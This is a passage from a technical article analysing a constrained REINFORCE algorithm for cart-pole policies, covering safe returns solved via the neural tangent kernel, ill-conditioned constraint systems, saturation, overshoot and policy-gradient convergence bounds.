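The test's larger limitations are that it averages over the episode, so errors of opposite sign in different states can cancel, and that it covers only states the agent had visited. The algorithm needs accurate predictions at individual constrained states that the agent may never visit, and Varga and colleagues don't report the error there.

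The agent in the test also had no constraints, so its updates contained no safe returns. Safe returns are largest in the first few episodes, when the policy is furthest from the prescribed probabilities. Varga and colleagues warn that the predicted change may then differ from the actual change and that large returns can make learning unstable.

The softmax alone can cause a considerable error at this stage. Suppose that the probability of pushing right is 0.5 and the algorithm wants to raise it to 0.95 in one update. The slope of the softmax is 0.25 here, so the linear prediction requires a gap of $0.45/0.25=1.8$ between the scores, but that gap gives a probability of 0.858. The prediction overestimates the change by about a quarter, even if the scores respond exactly as expected. Repeating the calculation from the new probability gives 0.928 after the second update and 0.947 after the third,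 so recomputing the gradients corrects most of the shortfall within a few episodes. This agrees with Varga and colleagues, who state that the constraints hold after two or three episodes, but the calculation leaves out the error from the network's own curvature.

### The kernel in trained networks

Most recent tests of the linear approximation concern fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing language model further on a narrower task. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel changes during fine-tuning but keeps a stable direction. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add a penalty on the distance from the original weights and derive a limit on how far the model can then depart from its linear approximation. They note that fine-tuning isn't always close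 to linear without such a penalty, and that too strong a penalty can hurt performance.

These results only weakly support using a constant kernel on the cart and pole, because a pretrained language model already has useful internal features, while the policy network starts from random weights. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), fully nonlinear networks provably need fewer examples than kernel methods on some problems because they learn features suited to the task. The one-update prediction allows for this learning as long as the program keeps recomputing the gradients.

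In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a different kind of linearity, over training time. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and fitted a straight line to each weight's value over the course of training. $R^2$ was typically near 0.8, compared with about 0.4 for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The log-probabilities of the output also followed nearly straight lines. Wang and colleagues attribute this linearity mainly to the noisy reward signal, and it persisted when they raised the learning rate tenfold. These results don't show that the kernel is constant, or how well a gradient predicts the effect of one update on an input outside the training data.

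In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) uses almost the same prediction as Varga and colleagues, but for log-probabilities and with the learning rate written out. He separates the softmax from the kernel of the scores and argues that the remaining error is negligible because developers use low learning rates and often limit the size of the gradient. The large safe returns of the first episodes tend to make the gradient larger.

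Tomihari also explains why updates can spread widely. Part of the kernel is the inner product of the features that the last layer receives for two inputs. In the two language models he measured, these features pointed in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66. He proves that if the inner products are never negative, this part of an update favours the rewarded output most strongly in every context, even where that output is inappropriate.

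The same reasoning applies to the cart-pole network. A ReLU neuron never has a negative output, so the inner product of two states' features cannot be negative either. When the agent pushes left and gets a positive return, the change to the output weights can therefore only raise the probability of a left push or leave it unchanged in every state, including those where the pole leans right. Changes to the hidden layer can offset this, and right pushes in the same episode have the opposite effect. The constraints for opposite leans still have to counteract this spread from one state to another.

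Researchers in deep reinforcement learning call such unintended changes churn. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) defines churn as the change in a network's output on inputs outside the training batch and relates it to the network's kernel. Churn in an unvisited state is the drift that Theorem 4 predicts.

The kernel can also deteriorate during training. According to *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026), random starting weights almost always give a sufficiently large network a full-rank kernel matrix, in which no row is a combination of the others. Reinforcement learning keeps training the same network on changing data, so later stages do not start from random weights and the guarantee no longer holds. If two constrained states have nearly identical rows, a small update cannot easily raise the probability of an action in one and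 lower it in the other.

*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) describes such a pattern in networks that had become hard to train further. In one of them, after only a few hundred steps, the kernel was close to a diagonal matrix plus a matrix of rank 1. An update to such a network changes the outputs for all other examples in nearly the same pattern, whichever example it trains on, apart from the direct effect on that example.

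St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026) report a more favourable result in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*. They prove that the kernel of an infinitely wide network stays constant in Q-learning even when the training batches change, and they derive a formula for the learned values. In a small grid world with a key and a locked door, the training error jumped whenever new data arrived, then quickly fell back to near zero. But this test used the formula instead of a neural network, and the formula predicted action values instead of probabilities, so the test doesn't show how stable the kernel of a finite policy network would be.

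## Solving for the returns that enforce the constraints

If learning from an episode would lower the probability of pushing right in a constrained state, an extra return for pushing right there can cancel the drop. After each episode, the constrained REINFORCE algorithm of Varga and colleagues calculates such a return, called a safe return, for every constrained state. The agent never earns these returns, and it doesn't have to visit the constrained states.

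### The algorithm line by line

The designer lists the constraints, and the program gives the network random weights. It then repeats these steps until training ends:

1. For each constrained region, choose one state in which to apply the constraint this time.
2. Let the agent play an episode with its current policy, and compute the return $G(k)$ of every step.
3. Predict the drift $d_i$, which is the change that this episode alone would cause in the probability of the prescribed action $a_i$ in each constrained state $s_i$.
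4. Calculate how much one unit of safe return in each constrained state would change the probabilities in all of them.
5. Solve for the safe returns $g_i$ that bring the probabilities to their targets.
6. Append the constrained states, the prescribed actions and the safe returns to the states, actions and returns of the episode.
7. Update the weights on this combined batch.

The last step is an ordinary REINFORCE update with a few extra terms:

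$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\Big[\sum_k G(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(a_k\mid s_k,\theta)+\sum_i g_i\,\nabla\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i,\theta)\Big]$$

The published pseudo-code puts the update inside a loop over the batch. A program that follows this literally changes the weights after every entry, so the later gradients no longer match the prediction. The program should add up all the gradients and update once, as the equation does. The pseudo-code also chooses the region states before the agent plays the episode, but one of the two selection rules needs the returns from that episode.

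### Equality constraints

Let $p_i$ be the current probability of the prescribed action in constrained state $i$, and $c_i$ its target. To first order, the update moves this probability to $p_i+d_i+\sum_j M_{ij}g_j$. The response matrix $M$ comes from the neural tangent kernel $\Theta$:

$$M_{ij}=\frac{\alpha\,\Theta\big((s_i,a_i),(s_j,a_j)\big)}{p_j}$$

For equality constraints, the program sets the predicted probabilities equal to the targets and solves a system of linear equations:

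$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,g_j=c_i-p_i-d_i$$

The right-hand side is the shortfall, the distance between the target and the probability that the episode alone would produce.

With a single constraint, the safe return is the shortfall in probability divided by the probability that each unit of safe return adds. Suppose that the probability of pushing right in the constrained state is 0.5, that the episode adds 0.20, and that each unit of safe return adds 0.06. For a target of exactly 0.95, the shortfall is $0.95-0.5-0.20=0.25$, so the safe return is $0.25/0.06\approx4.17$. For a target of exactly 0.6, the shortfall is −0.10 and the safe return is about −1.67. The return is negative because it must lower the probability to 0.6 from the 0.70 that the episode alone would have produced.

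Varga and colleagues name the solver "DGSEV", which is presumably a misspelling of DGESV, a standard routine for linear systems.

### Inequality constraints

If the designer only requires a probability of at least 0.6, the episode in the example has already done enough, and the safe return should be 0. In general, a lower bound turns the equation for its state into an inequality, which usually has many solutions. Varga and colleagues choose the one with the smallest sum of squared returns, so that the constraints interfere as little as possible with learning from the episode:

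$$\min_{g}\ \sum_i g_i^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j M_{ij}\,g_j\ \ge\ c_i-p_i-d_i\ \text{ for every }i$$

This is a convex quadratic program, and squaring penalises positive and negative returns equally. An upper bound reverses the inequality in its row.

| Constraint on pushing right | Safe return |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0.95 | 4.17 |
| At least 0.95 | 4.17 |
| Exactly 0.6 | −1.67 |
| At least 0.6 | 0 |

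The first two rows are the same because the smallest return that satisfies the bound gives a predicted probability of exactly 0.95. This leaves no margin for prediction error, so a designer who needs 0.95 with some reliability could set the bound to 0.97.

### When the equations have no useful solution

The linear system has a unique solution only if its matrix is invertible. Varga and colleagues state that the solution is unique because there are as many equations as unknowns, but that isn't enough. Suppose a designer prescribes the probabilities of both pushes in the same state, 0.05 for left and 0.95 for right. Anything that raises one probability lowers the other by the same amount, so one equation is the other multiplied by −1, and infinitely many pairs of returns solve them. If the targets were 0.10 and 0.95, which add up to more than 1, no pair would.

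A nearly singular matrix is more likely in practice, and it is harder to notice because the solver still returns an answer. Take two almost identical states, each with a probability of 0.5 of pushing right and no drift. One unit of safe return changes the probability in its own state by 0.06 and in the other state by 0.059:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.06&0.059\\0.059&0.06\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}g_1\\g_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.45\\-0.45\end{pmatrix}$$

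The right-hand side sets targets of 0.95 in one state and 0.05 in the other, and the solution is $g_1=450$ and $g_2=-450$. The returns are this large because their effects almost cancel, leaving a net effect of only $0.06-0.059=0.001$ per unit. If both targets were 0.95, the effects would add, and returns of 3.8 each would be enough.

Returns this large with opposite signs in neighbouring states indicate a conflict. They are also useless as a solution. If the true cross-effect were 0.0595 instead of 0.059, an error of less than 1%, the same returns would produce only half the intended change. The weights would also have to move about eleven times as far as if both targets were 0.95, which makes the linear prediction less accurate.

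*Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar, 2024) explains why close states cause this. Each eigenvalue of the kernel matrix measures how strongly the matrix responds to a certain pattern of returns, and the matrix is invertible if no eigenvalue is 0. In the example, the eigenvalue is 0.119 for equal returns and 0.001 for opposite returns. Karhadkar and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, random weights and inputs scaled to length 1, the smallest eigenvalue is very likely to be at most a constant times the distance between the two closest inputs. St-Arnaud and colleagues note that all the eigenvalues are strictly positive in an infinitely wide ReLU network. So an exact solution should usually exist for distinct inputs, but it may require very large returns.

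The units of the inputs affect how far apart the constrained states are. With the cart at position 2, the two constrained Cartpole states with opposite leans are only about 0.25 apart after each is scaled to length 1, because the cart's position is a much larger number than the pole's angle. Multiplying the angle by 10 before it enters the network would increase the distance to about 1.6. This change is easy to try before deleting a constraint.

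These results concern the network's raw output. When there are two actions and all the constraints are on the same push, the response matrix equals the kernel of the score gap with its rows and columns multiplied by factors that depend on the probabilities. The response matrix stays invertible unless one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1.

When the matrix is invertible, the solver can also find a solution to some constraints that contradict each other. Suppose four actions each have a probability of 0.25 and the designer requires at least 0.95 for two of them. The linear prediction can meet both requirements by lowering the other two probabilities to −0.45 each. If the update can change the actions' scores independently, the real probabilities of the two constrained actions would be about 0.5 each, and the program would compute large returns again after the next episode. The sum test on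 the bounds in each state is therefore still necessary, even if the solver reports success.

### Slack variables

Varga and colleagues suggest slack variables for conflicting constraints but don't fix their form. With one variable $\xi_i\ge0$ per bound, a common choice is

$$\min_{g,\,\xi}\ \sum_i g_i^2+\rho\sum_i\xi_i^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j M_{ij}\,g_j+\xi_i\ \ge\ c_i-p_i-d_i$$

where $\rho$ is the price. With $\rho=10{,}000$, missing a bound by 0.1 costs as much as a safe return of 10. For the two conflicting states, treated as a lower and an upper bound, the returns drop from ±450 to about ±4.5. The probabilities hardly move from 0.5, so both bounds remain violated by about 0.45. For the single state with a target of at least 0.95, the same price reduces the safe return only from 4.17 to 4.05, and the predicted probability misses the bound by 0.007. Slack therefore gives up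 almost entirely on the conflicting pair and costs the compatible constraint very little. Large values of $\xi_i$ also show the designer which rules are in conflict.

### Saturation

The effect of a safe return depends on the current probability. With two actions, one unit of safe return changes the gap between the scores by $\alpha(1-p)K$, where $K$ is the squared length of the gap's gradient. The softmax then converts a small change in the gap into a change in probability that is $p(1-p)$ times as large. The response of a state to its own safe return is therefore proportional to

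$$p\,(1-p)^2$$

The following table keeps $K$ and the learning rate fixed, so that the response at 0.5 is 0.06 as in the example:

| Current probability | Change per unit of safe return | Return needed to add 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0047 | 2.1 |
| 0.33 | 0.071 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.0011 | 8.8 |

Compared with its effect at a probability of 0.5, a given return changes an action's probability about 13 times less at 0.01 and about 53 times less at 0.95. A program that keeps a policy at its bound of 0.95 against an adverse episode may therefore need larger returns than you would expect from the small change in probability.

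Policy gradients generally weaken in this way. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves a similar limit for a language model whose answer is a success, a fallback or an error. As the probability $p$ of any of these outcomes approaches 1, the gradient is at most a constant times $1-p$. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2021) reports that standard estimators need many updates to recover when a policy has settled on bad actions. Safe returns can speed up this recovery because the program makes them larger when the response is weak, but larger returns create a different problem.

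### Overshoot

Suppose an earlier episode has left the probability of pushing right at 0.01, and the target is 0.95. At 0.01, each unit of return raises the probability by only 0.0047, so the program computes a safe return of about 200. This is far too large, because the softmax is nearly flat at 0.01 and becomes much steeper as the score gap rises. A return of 200 moves the gap from −4.6 to about 90, but a gap of 2.94 is enough for a probability of 0.95.

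With a lower bound, the policy then satisfies the constraint, but the agent almost never tries the other push in that state, and much of the change spreads to similar states through the shared weights. With an equality constraint, the program can't undo the mistake, because in 32-bit arithmetic the probability rounds to 1 and the gradient becomes 0, so no safe return can change the probability.

The first update from 0.5 instead falls short, reaching about 0.86. From 0.2, the two errors nearly cancel, and the update reaches about 0.96.

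The error from the network's own curvature also grows with the return. A safe return multiplies the learning rate for its state, so doubling the return roughly quadruples this error. Varga and colleagues don't limit the size of safe returns.

Limiting the change in probability doesn't prevent overshooting. If the program aimed only for 0.11 in the first episode, the linear prediction would still require a score change of about 10, which would take the probability from 0.01 to 0.996. With two actions, solving for the score gap directly is better. Moving the gap from −4.6 to 2.94 takes a safe return of about 16 instead of 200, and the program can spread the change over several episodes, for example by moving the gap by at most 2 per episode.

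*SafeMPO*, a method for constrained reinforcement learning, also moves the policy toward the safe set in increments instead of projecting it there at once. The paper reports that this improves stability, particularly early in training. However, with smaller steps the policy takes longer to satisfy the constraints, which matters if the agent is learning on a real machine.

### A safe return is an imitation weight

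The extra term for each constraint, $g_i\nabla\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i,\theta)$, is the gradient of an imitation term with weight $g_i$. This weight changes after every episode because the program solves for it again.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to reproduce example answers. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) writes this as a policy update with a coefficient of 1 on every demonstrated word or word fragment, and treats reweighting methods as changes to that coefficient. Safe returns are also coefficients in a policy update, but they are calculated from a target probability and can be zero or negative.

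*GFT* (2026) shows what would happen if the model had to find the demonstrated answer by sampling, with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Each match would need a weight of $1/\pi$ to give the same average update as training on the answer directly. At a probability of 0.01, the agent would match the designer's action about once in a hundred tries, and that match would have a weight of 100. Appending the constrained state to the batch avoids the resulting noise because every update includes the designer's action, however rarely the agent would choose it.

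Some methods reduce the weight as the model improves. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) subtracts the model's current probability of success from the usual weight of 1. In a constrained state, a weight of $1-p$ would push the score gap in proportion to $(1-p)^2$, which is a hundred times weaker at 0.95 than at 0.5. A shrinking weight suits examples the model has already learned, but unlike a safe return, which grows as the drift grows, it can't hold a bound against a reward that keeps pushing the other way.

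Negative safe returns need extra care when there are more than two actions, because they can shift the relative probabilities of the other actions. Suppose four actions have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the designer wants the first to become rare. A negative return lowers its score and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities, so the second action gains the most. If $\alpha g=-2$ and the update changes only these four scores, the probabilities become about 0.19, 0.55, 0.20 and 0.06. The second action's share of the three alternatives' combined probability rises from 60% to 68%, although the designer expressed no preference among them. A mask would keep that share at 60%.

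*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) calls this effect probability squeezing and credits Ren and Sutherland (2025) with describing it. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the effect can also spread to other inputs. Later rewards can favour a different alternative, so a single update doesn't determine the final policy. The problem is smaller on Lunar Lander, where Varga and colleagues prescribe only lower bounds, although an equality constraint or a conflict between states can still produce negative returns.

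### Least returns or least change in the weights

The sum of squared returns is a convenient objective, but the size of a return is a poor measure of how much it disturbs the policy. Suppose the right push has a probability of 0.95, exactly its lower bound, and the episode is about to reduce the score gap by 0.5. With the numbers in the table above, the program needs a return of about 21 on the right push. If the designer instead wrote the rule as an upper bound of 0.05 on the left push, the program would need a return of about −1.1 on the left push, which would change the weights by exactly the same amount.

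The Cartpole constraints of Varga and colleagues include both upper and lower bounds on the probability of pushing left. If a program applies them as written, two mirror-image states at their bounds need returns that differ by a factor of 19, and the objective penalizes the larger return 361 times as much.

Minimising squared returns can also change a state that needs no correction. Suppose that the safe action has a probability of 0.5 in each of two constrained states, and that one unit of safe return adds 0.06 to that probability in its own state and 0.03 in the other. The first state is 0.25 below its lower bound, and the second is well above its own. A return of 4.17 in the first state alone would be enough to correct the shortfall. But returns of 3.33 in the first state and 1.67 in the second also correct it and have a smaller sum of squares, so they are the quadratic program's solution.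 They raise the second state's probability by 0.20 instead of 0.125.

The alternative is to look for the smallest extra change in the weights. If $w$ is this change and $J$ is the table with one gradient $\nabla\pi(a_i\mid s_i,\theta)$ per row, the program solves

$$\min_w\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Jw\ge b$$

where $b$ lists the shortfalls. The result is the update closest to that of plain REINFORCE among those that meet the bounds to first order. The problem seems much larger because $w$ has an entry for every weight, but an equivalent problem has only one variable per constraint:

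$$\min_{v\ge0}\ \tfrac12\,v^\top\Theta v-b^\top v,\qquad w=J^\top v$$

$\Theta=JJ^\top$ is the same kernel table among the constrained states that the program already has. The solution is still a set of safe returns, $g_i=p_iv_i/\alpha$. For lower bounds, these returns are never negative, and a bound that the policy exceeds after the update gets a return of 0. In the example with two states, this objective gives returns of 4.17 and 0.

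*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) uses this construction to protect a network's earlier skills while it learns new tasks. The constraints forbid any update that increases the error on stored examples from any earlier task. If a proposed update would break a constraint, the program replaces it with the closest update that satisfies them all. One of the paper's networks had 1,109,240 weights, but with 20 tasks the equivalent problem had at most 19 variables.

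In a test with images of rotated digits, the protected network averaged 0.86 accuracy after one pass through the data, compared with 0.53 for an unprotected network of the same design. This supports the method for image classification, but not yet for action probabilities. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also found it useful to add a small constant to the solved values, which pushed the update further in the direction that helped earlier tasks.

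Equality constraints with an invertible matrix have only one solution, so the choice of objective makes no difference. For inequalities, minimizing the change in the weights is the better default because it doesn't depend on how the designer phrases a rule and needs no additional kernel evaluations. Varga and colleagues don't compare the two objectives.

In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) also solve a convex program at every update, but for problems with estimated value functions. They aim for a policy that is safe whenever training stops.

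### Baselines and computing cost

Many versions of REINFORCE subtract a baseline, usually an estimate of the state's value, from each return to reduce noise in the gradient. Varga and colleagues subtract it from the episode's returns but not from the safe returns, because each safe return is the solution of an equation and the update has to use its exact value. If the program subtracted a baseline of 50 from a safe return of 4.17, the result would be about −46, and the update would reduce the probability of pushing right almost to 0.

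The program also has to predict the drift from the returns that the update will use, after subtracting the baseline. If it rescales the returns to a standard spread, it should do so before solving for the safe returns, and it should not rescale the safe returns. If it averages the gradients over the batch instead of adding them, it needs to scale the drift and the response matrix by the same factor.

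Solving the equations takes little time compared with evaluating the kernel. With 18 constraints and 200 steps, the full method evaluates $18\times(200+18)=3{,}924$ kernel entries for the actions taken. Each entry is an inner product over the Cartpole network's weights, of which there are about 35,000, so the kernel takes roughly 137 million multiplications, while solving the linear system takes a few thousand operations. Computing the drift from the episode's total weight change reduces the number of inner products from 3,924 to 342.

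### Choosing a state in a constrained region

Solving a regional constraint exactly would mean finding a function that assigns a return to every state in the region, which is a non-convex problem. Varga and colleagues instead divide the region into a grid and apply the constraint at one grid point per episode. They give two rules for selecting the point, which can change between episodes.

The largest-return rule calculates the safe return that each grid point would need if it were the only constraint, and picks the point with the highest value:

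$$\frac{c-p(t)-d(t)}{m(t)}$$

Here $p(t)$ and $d(t)$ are the probability and the drift at grid point $t$, and $m(t)$ is how strongly that point responds to its own return. The rule assumes that $m(t)$ is positive. This is true except where the gradient is zero, because $m(t)$ is a squared gradient length multiplied by $\alpha/p(t)$.

The largest-deviation rule picks the point where the policy is furthest below its bound, as measured by $c-p(t)$. It ignores the drift and takes much less computation than the largest-return rule. For six regions with 50 points each and a 200-step episode, the largest-return rule takes about 60,000 kernel evaluations. The largest-deviation rule needs only the network's output at 300 points, then the kernel entries for the six points it selects. Varga and colleagues used the largest-deviation rule for their regional Cartpole experiment.

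The two rules can choose very different points because of saturation. Suppose the bound is 0.95, there is no drift, and one point in the region has a probability of 0.5 while another has 0.9. With the response from the earlier table, the point at 0.5 needs a return of 7.5 and the point at 0.9 needs about 11.6, so the largest-return rule picks the point at 0.9, which already nearly satisfies the bound. If the score gaps at both points always move together, the return chosen by this rule raises the point at 0.5 only to about 0.64. The return chosen by the largest-deviation rule raises it to about 0.86 and raises the point at 0.9 to 0.98. In this case the largest-deviation rule makes faster progress as well as needing less computation.

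Both rules resemble the exchange method for problems with infinitely many constraints. Zhang, Peng and colleagues apply this method in *Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2023) to cost limits that must hold at every point of a continuous set, such as a pollution limit at every location on a ship's route. Their program solves the problem with a few constraints, adds the constraint that the solution violates most, and repeats until the largest violation is small enough. They argue that using a fixed grid of constraints makes no use of the similarity between neighbouring ones.

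Zhang and colleagues keep earlier constraints on the list, whereas Varga and colleagues apply one per region and choose a new one after each episode. A correction at one end of a region could therefore undo an earlier correction at the other end. Keeping the last few selected states as additional constraints would reduce this risk, and Varga and colleagues mention that several states per region could be used. Their pseudo-code appends each new state to the list without removing the old one. Taken literally, it would add six constraints per episode in the Cartpole experiment, but the description of that experiment makes clear that only six apply at a time.

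Neither rule guarantees that the policy obeys the bound throughout the region. *Provably Robust Semi-Infinite Program Under Collision Constraints via Subdivision* (2023) points out that most exchange methods add a constraint only after the solution has violated it, and that none is known to guarantee that all the constraints hold. Both rules here also act only after a violation. They can miss a violation between two grid points, and they correct one at a grid point only after the agent has played an episode with the faulty policy.

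### The four-disk demonstration

Varga and colleagues tested both rules on their four regions with arbitrary prescriptions. The regions are disks of radius 0.05 in the plane of the pole's angle and angular velocity, with the cart at rest in the middle of the track. They divided each disk into 30 points.

| Angle | Angular velocity | Probability of pushing left |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.2 | At least 0.95 |
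| −0.2 | 0.2 | At most 0.05 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | At most 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | At least 0.95 |

The prescriptions alternate around the square, so the policy network has to learn a nonlinear function, which makes the test harder than the normal balancing rules. If the score gap were linear in the state, its values at two opposite corners would have the same sum as its values at the other two, so it couldn't be strongly positive at one pair and strongly negative at the other.

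The untrained network pushed left with a probability of about 0.5 everywhere, so at first the required return and the deviation were almost the same throughout each disk. Both then fell from episode to episode. By the ninth episode, the required return was 0 under the largest-return rule, and so was the deviation under the largest-deviation rule. Until then, the large safe returns had outweighed most of what the agent could have learned from its own episodes. Under both rules, the agent was therefore learning mainly from the same four prescriptions, which also explains why the final policies differed only slightly.

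## Whether training converges

Varga and colleagues write that their algorithm converges within a few episodes if the constraints are right. This could mean that the policy comes to satisfy the constraints, that the weights stop changing, or that the final policy is the best one the constraints allow. A policy can satisfy every constraint while its weights keep changing. The weights can also settle on a policy that satisfies every constraint but earns much less reward than another permitted policy. They support their statement with simulations but don't prove convergence in any of these senses.

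### The guarantee for plain REINFORCE

The standard theory makes two assumptions. The expected return $J$ must be smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the weights move. The estimated gradient must also be correct on average, with an expected squared error of at most $\sigma^2$. If the learning rate $\alpha$ is at most $1/L$, one update then raises the expected return, on average, by at least

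$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert^2-\frac{L\alpha^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

The first term is the gain from moving uphill, and the second is the possible loss from noise. Over $N$ updates, the total gain cannot exceed $D$, the gap between the starting policy's expected return and the highest possible one. Adding up the updates and rearranging gives

$$\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbb E\lVert\nabla J(\theta_t)\rVert^2\ \le\ \frac{2D}{\alpha N}+L\alpha\sigma^2$$

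Suppose that $D=100$, $L=10$ and $\sigma^2=50$:

| Episodes per update | Updates | Learning rate | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 5 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.00063 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

In the first row, almost all of the bound comes from noise, so more updates wouldn't help. Averaging 100 episodes per update divides the noise term by 100, but a million such updates take 100 million episodes. If training is limited to a million episodes, lowering the learning rate gives a better bound than averaging at the original rate.

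With the best learning rate, the bound on the squared gradient is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, so halving the gradient's length takes 16 times as many episodes. *Momentum-Based Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) expresses this rate as on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ episodes to reach a gradient of length $\epsilon$. Variance reduction, which combines new gradient estimates with older ones, lowers this to $\epsilon^{-3}$. Earlier proofs assumed that the weights correcting for the older policy have bounded variance, but their variance can be infinite. *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026) removes that assumption by using bounded weights. According to *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* (2025), reusing all earlier episodes improves the rate further.

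None of this explains the convergence within a few episodes that Varga and colleagues report. With a learning rate of 0.0001, 500 episodes and $D=100$, the first term alone is 4,000. The speed must come from the prescribed probabilities, which already contain much of the solution.

Their network doesn't clearly meet the assumptions either. *An Improved Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (2019) gets smoothness by assuming bounds on the first and second derivatives of the policy's log-probabilities. In a network with a hidden layer, the derivative with respect to a hidden weight contains an output weight, so it can grow without limit as the weights grow. A ReLU neuron also has no second derivative at zero. The bounds could hold for a network with a smooth activation function if its weights stay within a limited range.

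### Stationary points and bias

A small gradient doesn't imply a good policy. In the earlier example, pushing left is worth 1 and pushing right is worth 3. If the only weight is the score gap and the agent pushes right with probability 0.001, its expected return is 1.002, almost the worst possible. But the gradient is $2\times0.001\times0.999\approx0.002$, and its square is 0.000004. The bound can be met on this plateau, at a maximum, or at a saddle point, where the return rises in some directions and falls in others.

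The bound also applies to an average over all updates, so the last policy may have a larger gradient than earlier ones. For this reason, the algorithm in *Momentum-Based Policy Gradient Methods* outputs a policy chosen at random from the whole run. With a constant learning rate, noise can keep the weights changing indefinitely.

Cutting episodes short adds a bias that more data cannot remove. If the task continues indefinitely but the program stops after $T$ steps, and rewards are at most $R$ in size, the missing part of the return is at most $R\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$. With $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, stopping after 200 steps omits up to 13.4 out of a possible 100, and reducing this limit to 0.01 takes about 917 steps. Papini and colleagues note that the number of steps needed grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy. A gradient bias of length $B$ adds $B^2$ to the bound on the average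 squared gradient.

The cart and pole task itself ends after 200 steps, so no reward is missing. With discounting, however, Varga and colleagues introduce a different bias by leaving the power of $\gamma$ out of the update.

### Where training provably finds the best policy

Proving global convergence requires relating the gradient to the shortfall from the best policy. One way is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient to be at least a positive constant times the shortfall. A small gradient then implies a nearly optimal policy. The plateau shows why this condition is hard to meet with softmax policies. The shortfall there is about 2 while the squared gradient is 0.000004, so the constant can be at most 0.000002, and this limit shrinks to zero as the probability does.

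A table with separate scores for each state avoids part of the problem. The derivative of $J$ with respect to one score is the expected discounted number of visits to the state, times the action's probability, times the action's advantage. The advantage is how much more return the action leads to than the policy's average in that state. If the agent can reach every state and all the scores are finite, a zero gradient means every advantage is zero, so no action is better than the current policy. A proof still has to show that training doesn't stall as probabilities approach zero. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with REINFORCE* (2020) analyses updates from a single episode or a fixed number of episodes, whereas earlier proofs needed exact gradients or ever larger batches.

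Continuous states undermine this argument. The agent visits only a tiny fraction of them, and because all states share the policy's weights, gradient contributions that would improve different states can cancel. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) proves that the shortfall still shrinks exponentially when states and actions are continuous. The proof requires the policy's scores to be linear in fixed features that can also represent the action values, up to a term that depends only on the state. It also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, so it doesn't cover training on sampled episodes.

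It also requires an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness and changes the best policy. With a bonus of weight $\tau$, the best probability of pushing right in the state with values 1 and 3 is $1/(1+e^{-2/\tau})$. This is 0.88 for $\tau=1$, and a designer who wants at least 0.95 needs $\tau$ below about 0.68.

Another favourable case is linear-quadratic control, where the state responds linearly to the action, the cost is quadratic, and the policy is a linear feedback rule. *From Ticks to Flows* (2026) cites the proof by Fazel, Ge, Kakade and Mesbahi that policy gradients converge globally on such problems. A cart and pole is approximately linear near upright, but the proof doesn't apply to the benchmark, which allows only two possible pushes and gives a constant reward until the pole falls.

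Proofs for very wide networks rely on the network being nearly linear in its weights. St-Arnaud and colleagues describe a result by Xu and Gu (2020) that deep Q-learning finds the optimal policy at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ if the network is wide enough. That result is about learned action values, which REINFORCE doesn't use. A policy gradient version would also need the network to stay close to its linear approximation for the whole run, and the large safe returns of the first episodes make this harder.

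### Choosing steps that never make the policy worse

A program can also aim for steady improvement instead of the best policy. Papini and colleagues identify a family of policies, including Gaussian and softmax policies, for which $J$ is smooth and $L$ is easy to calculate. They use these properties to derive a lower bound on the improvement from an update, then choose the learning rate and the number of episodes so that the bound stays positive with high probability.

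The reasoning behind such rules is short. Let $\hat g$ be the estimated gradient, and suppose that its error is very likely at most $e$. By smoothness, an update with learning rate $\alpha$ then improves the expected return by at least

$$\alpha\lVert\hat g\rVert\big(\lVert\hat g\rVert-e\big)-\frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\lVert\hat g\rVert^2$$

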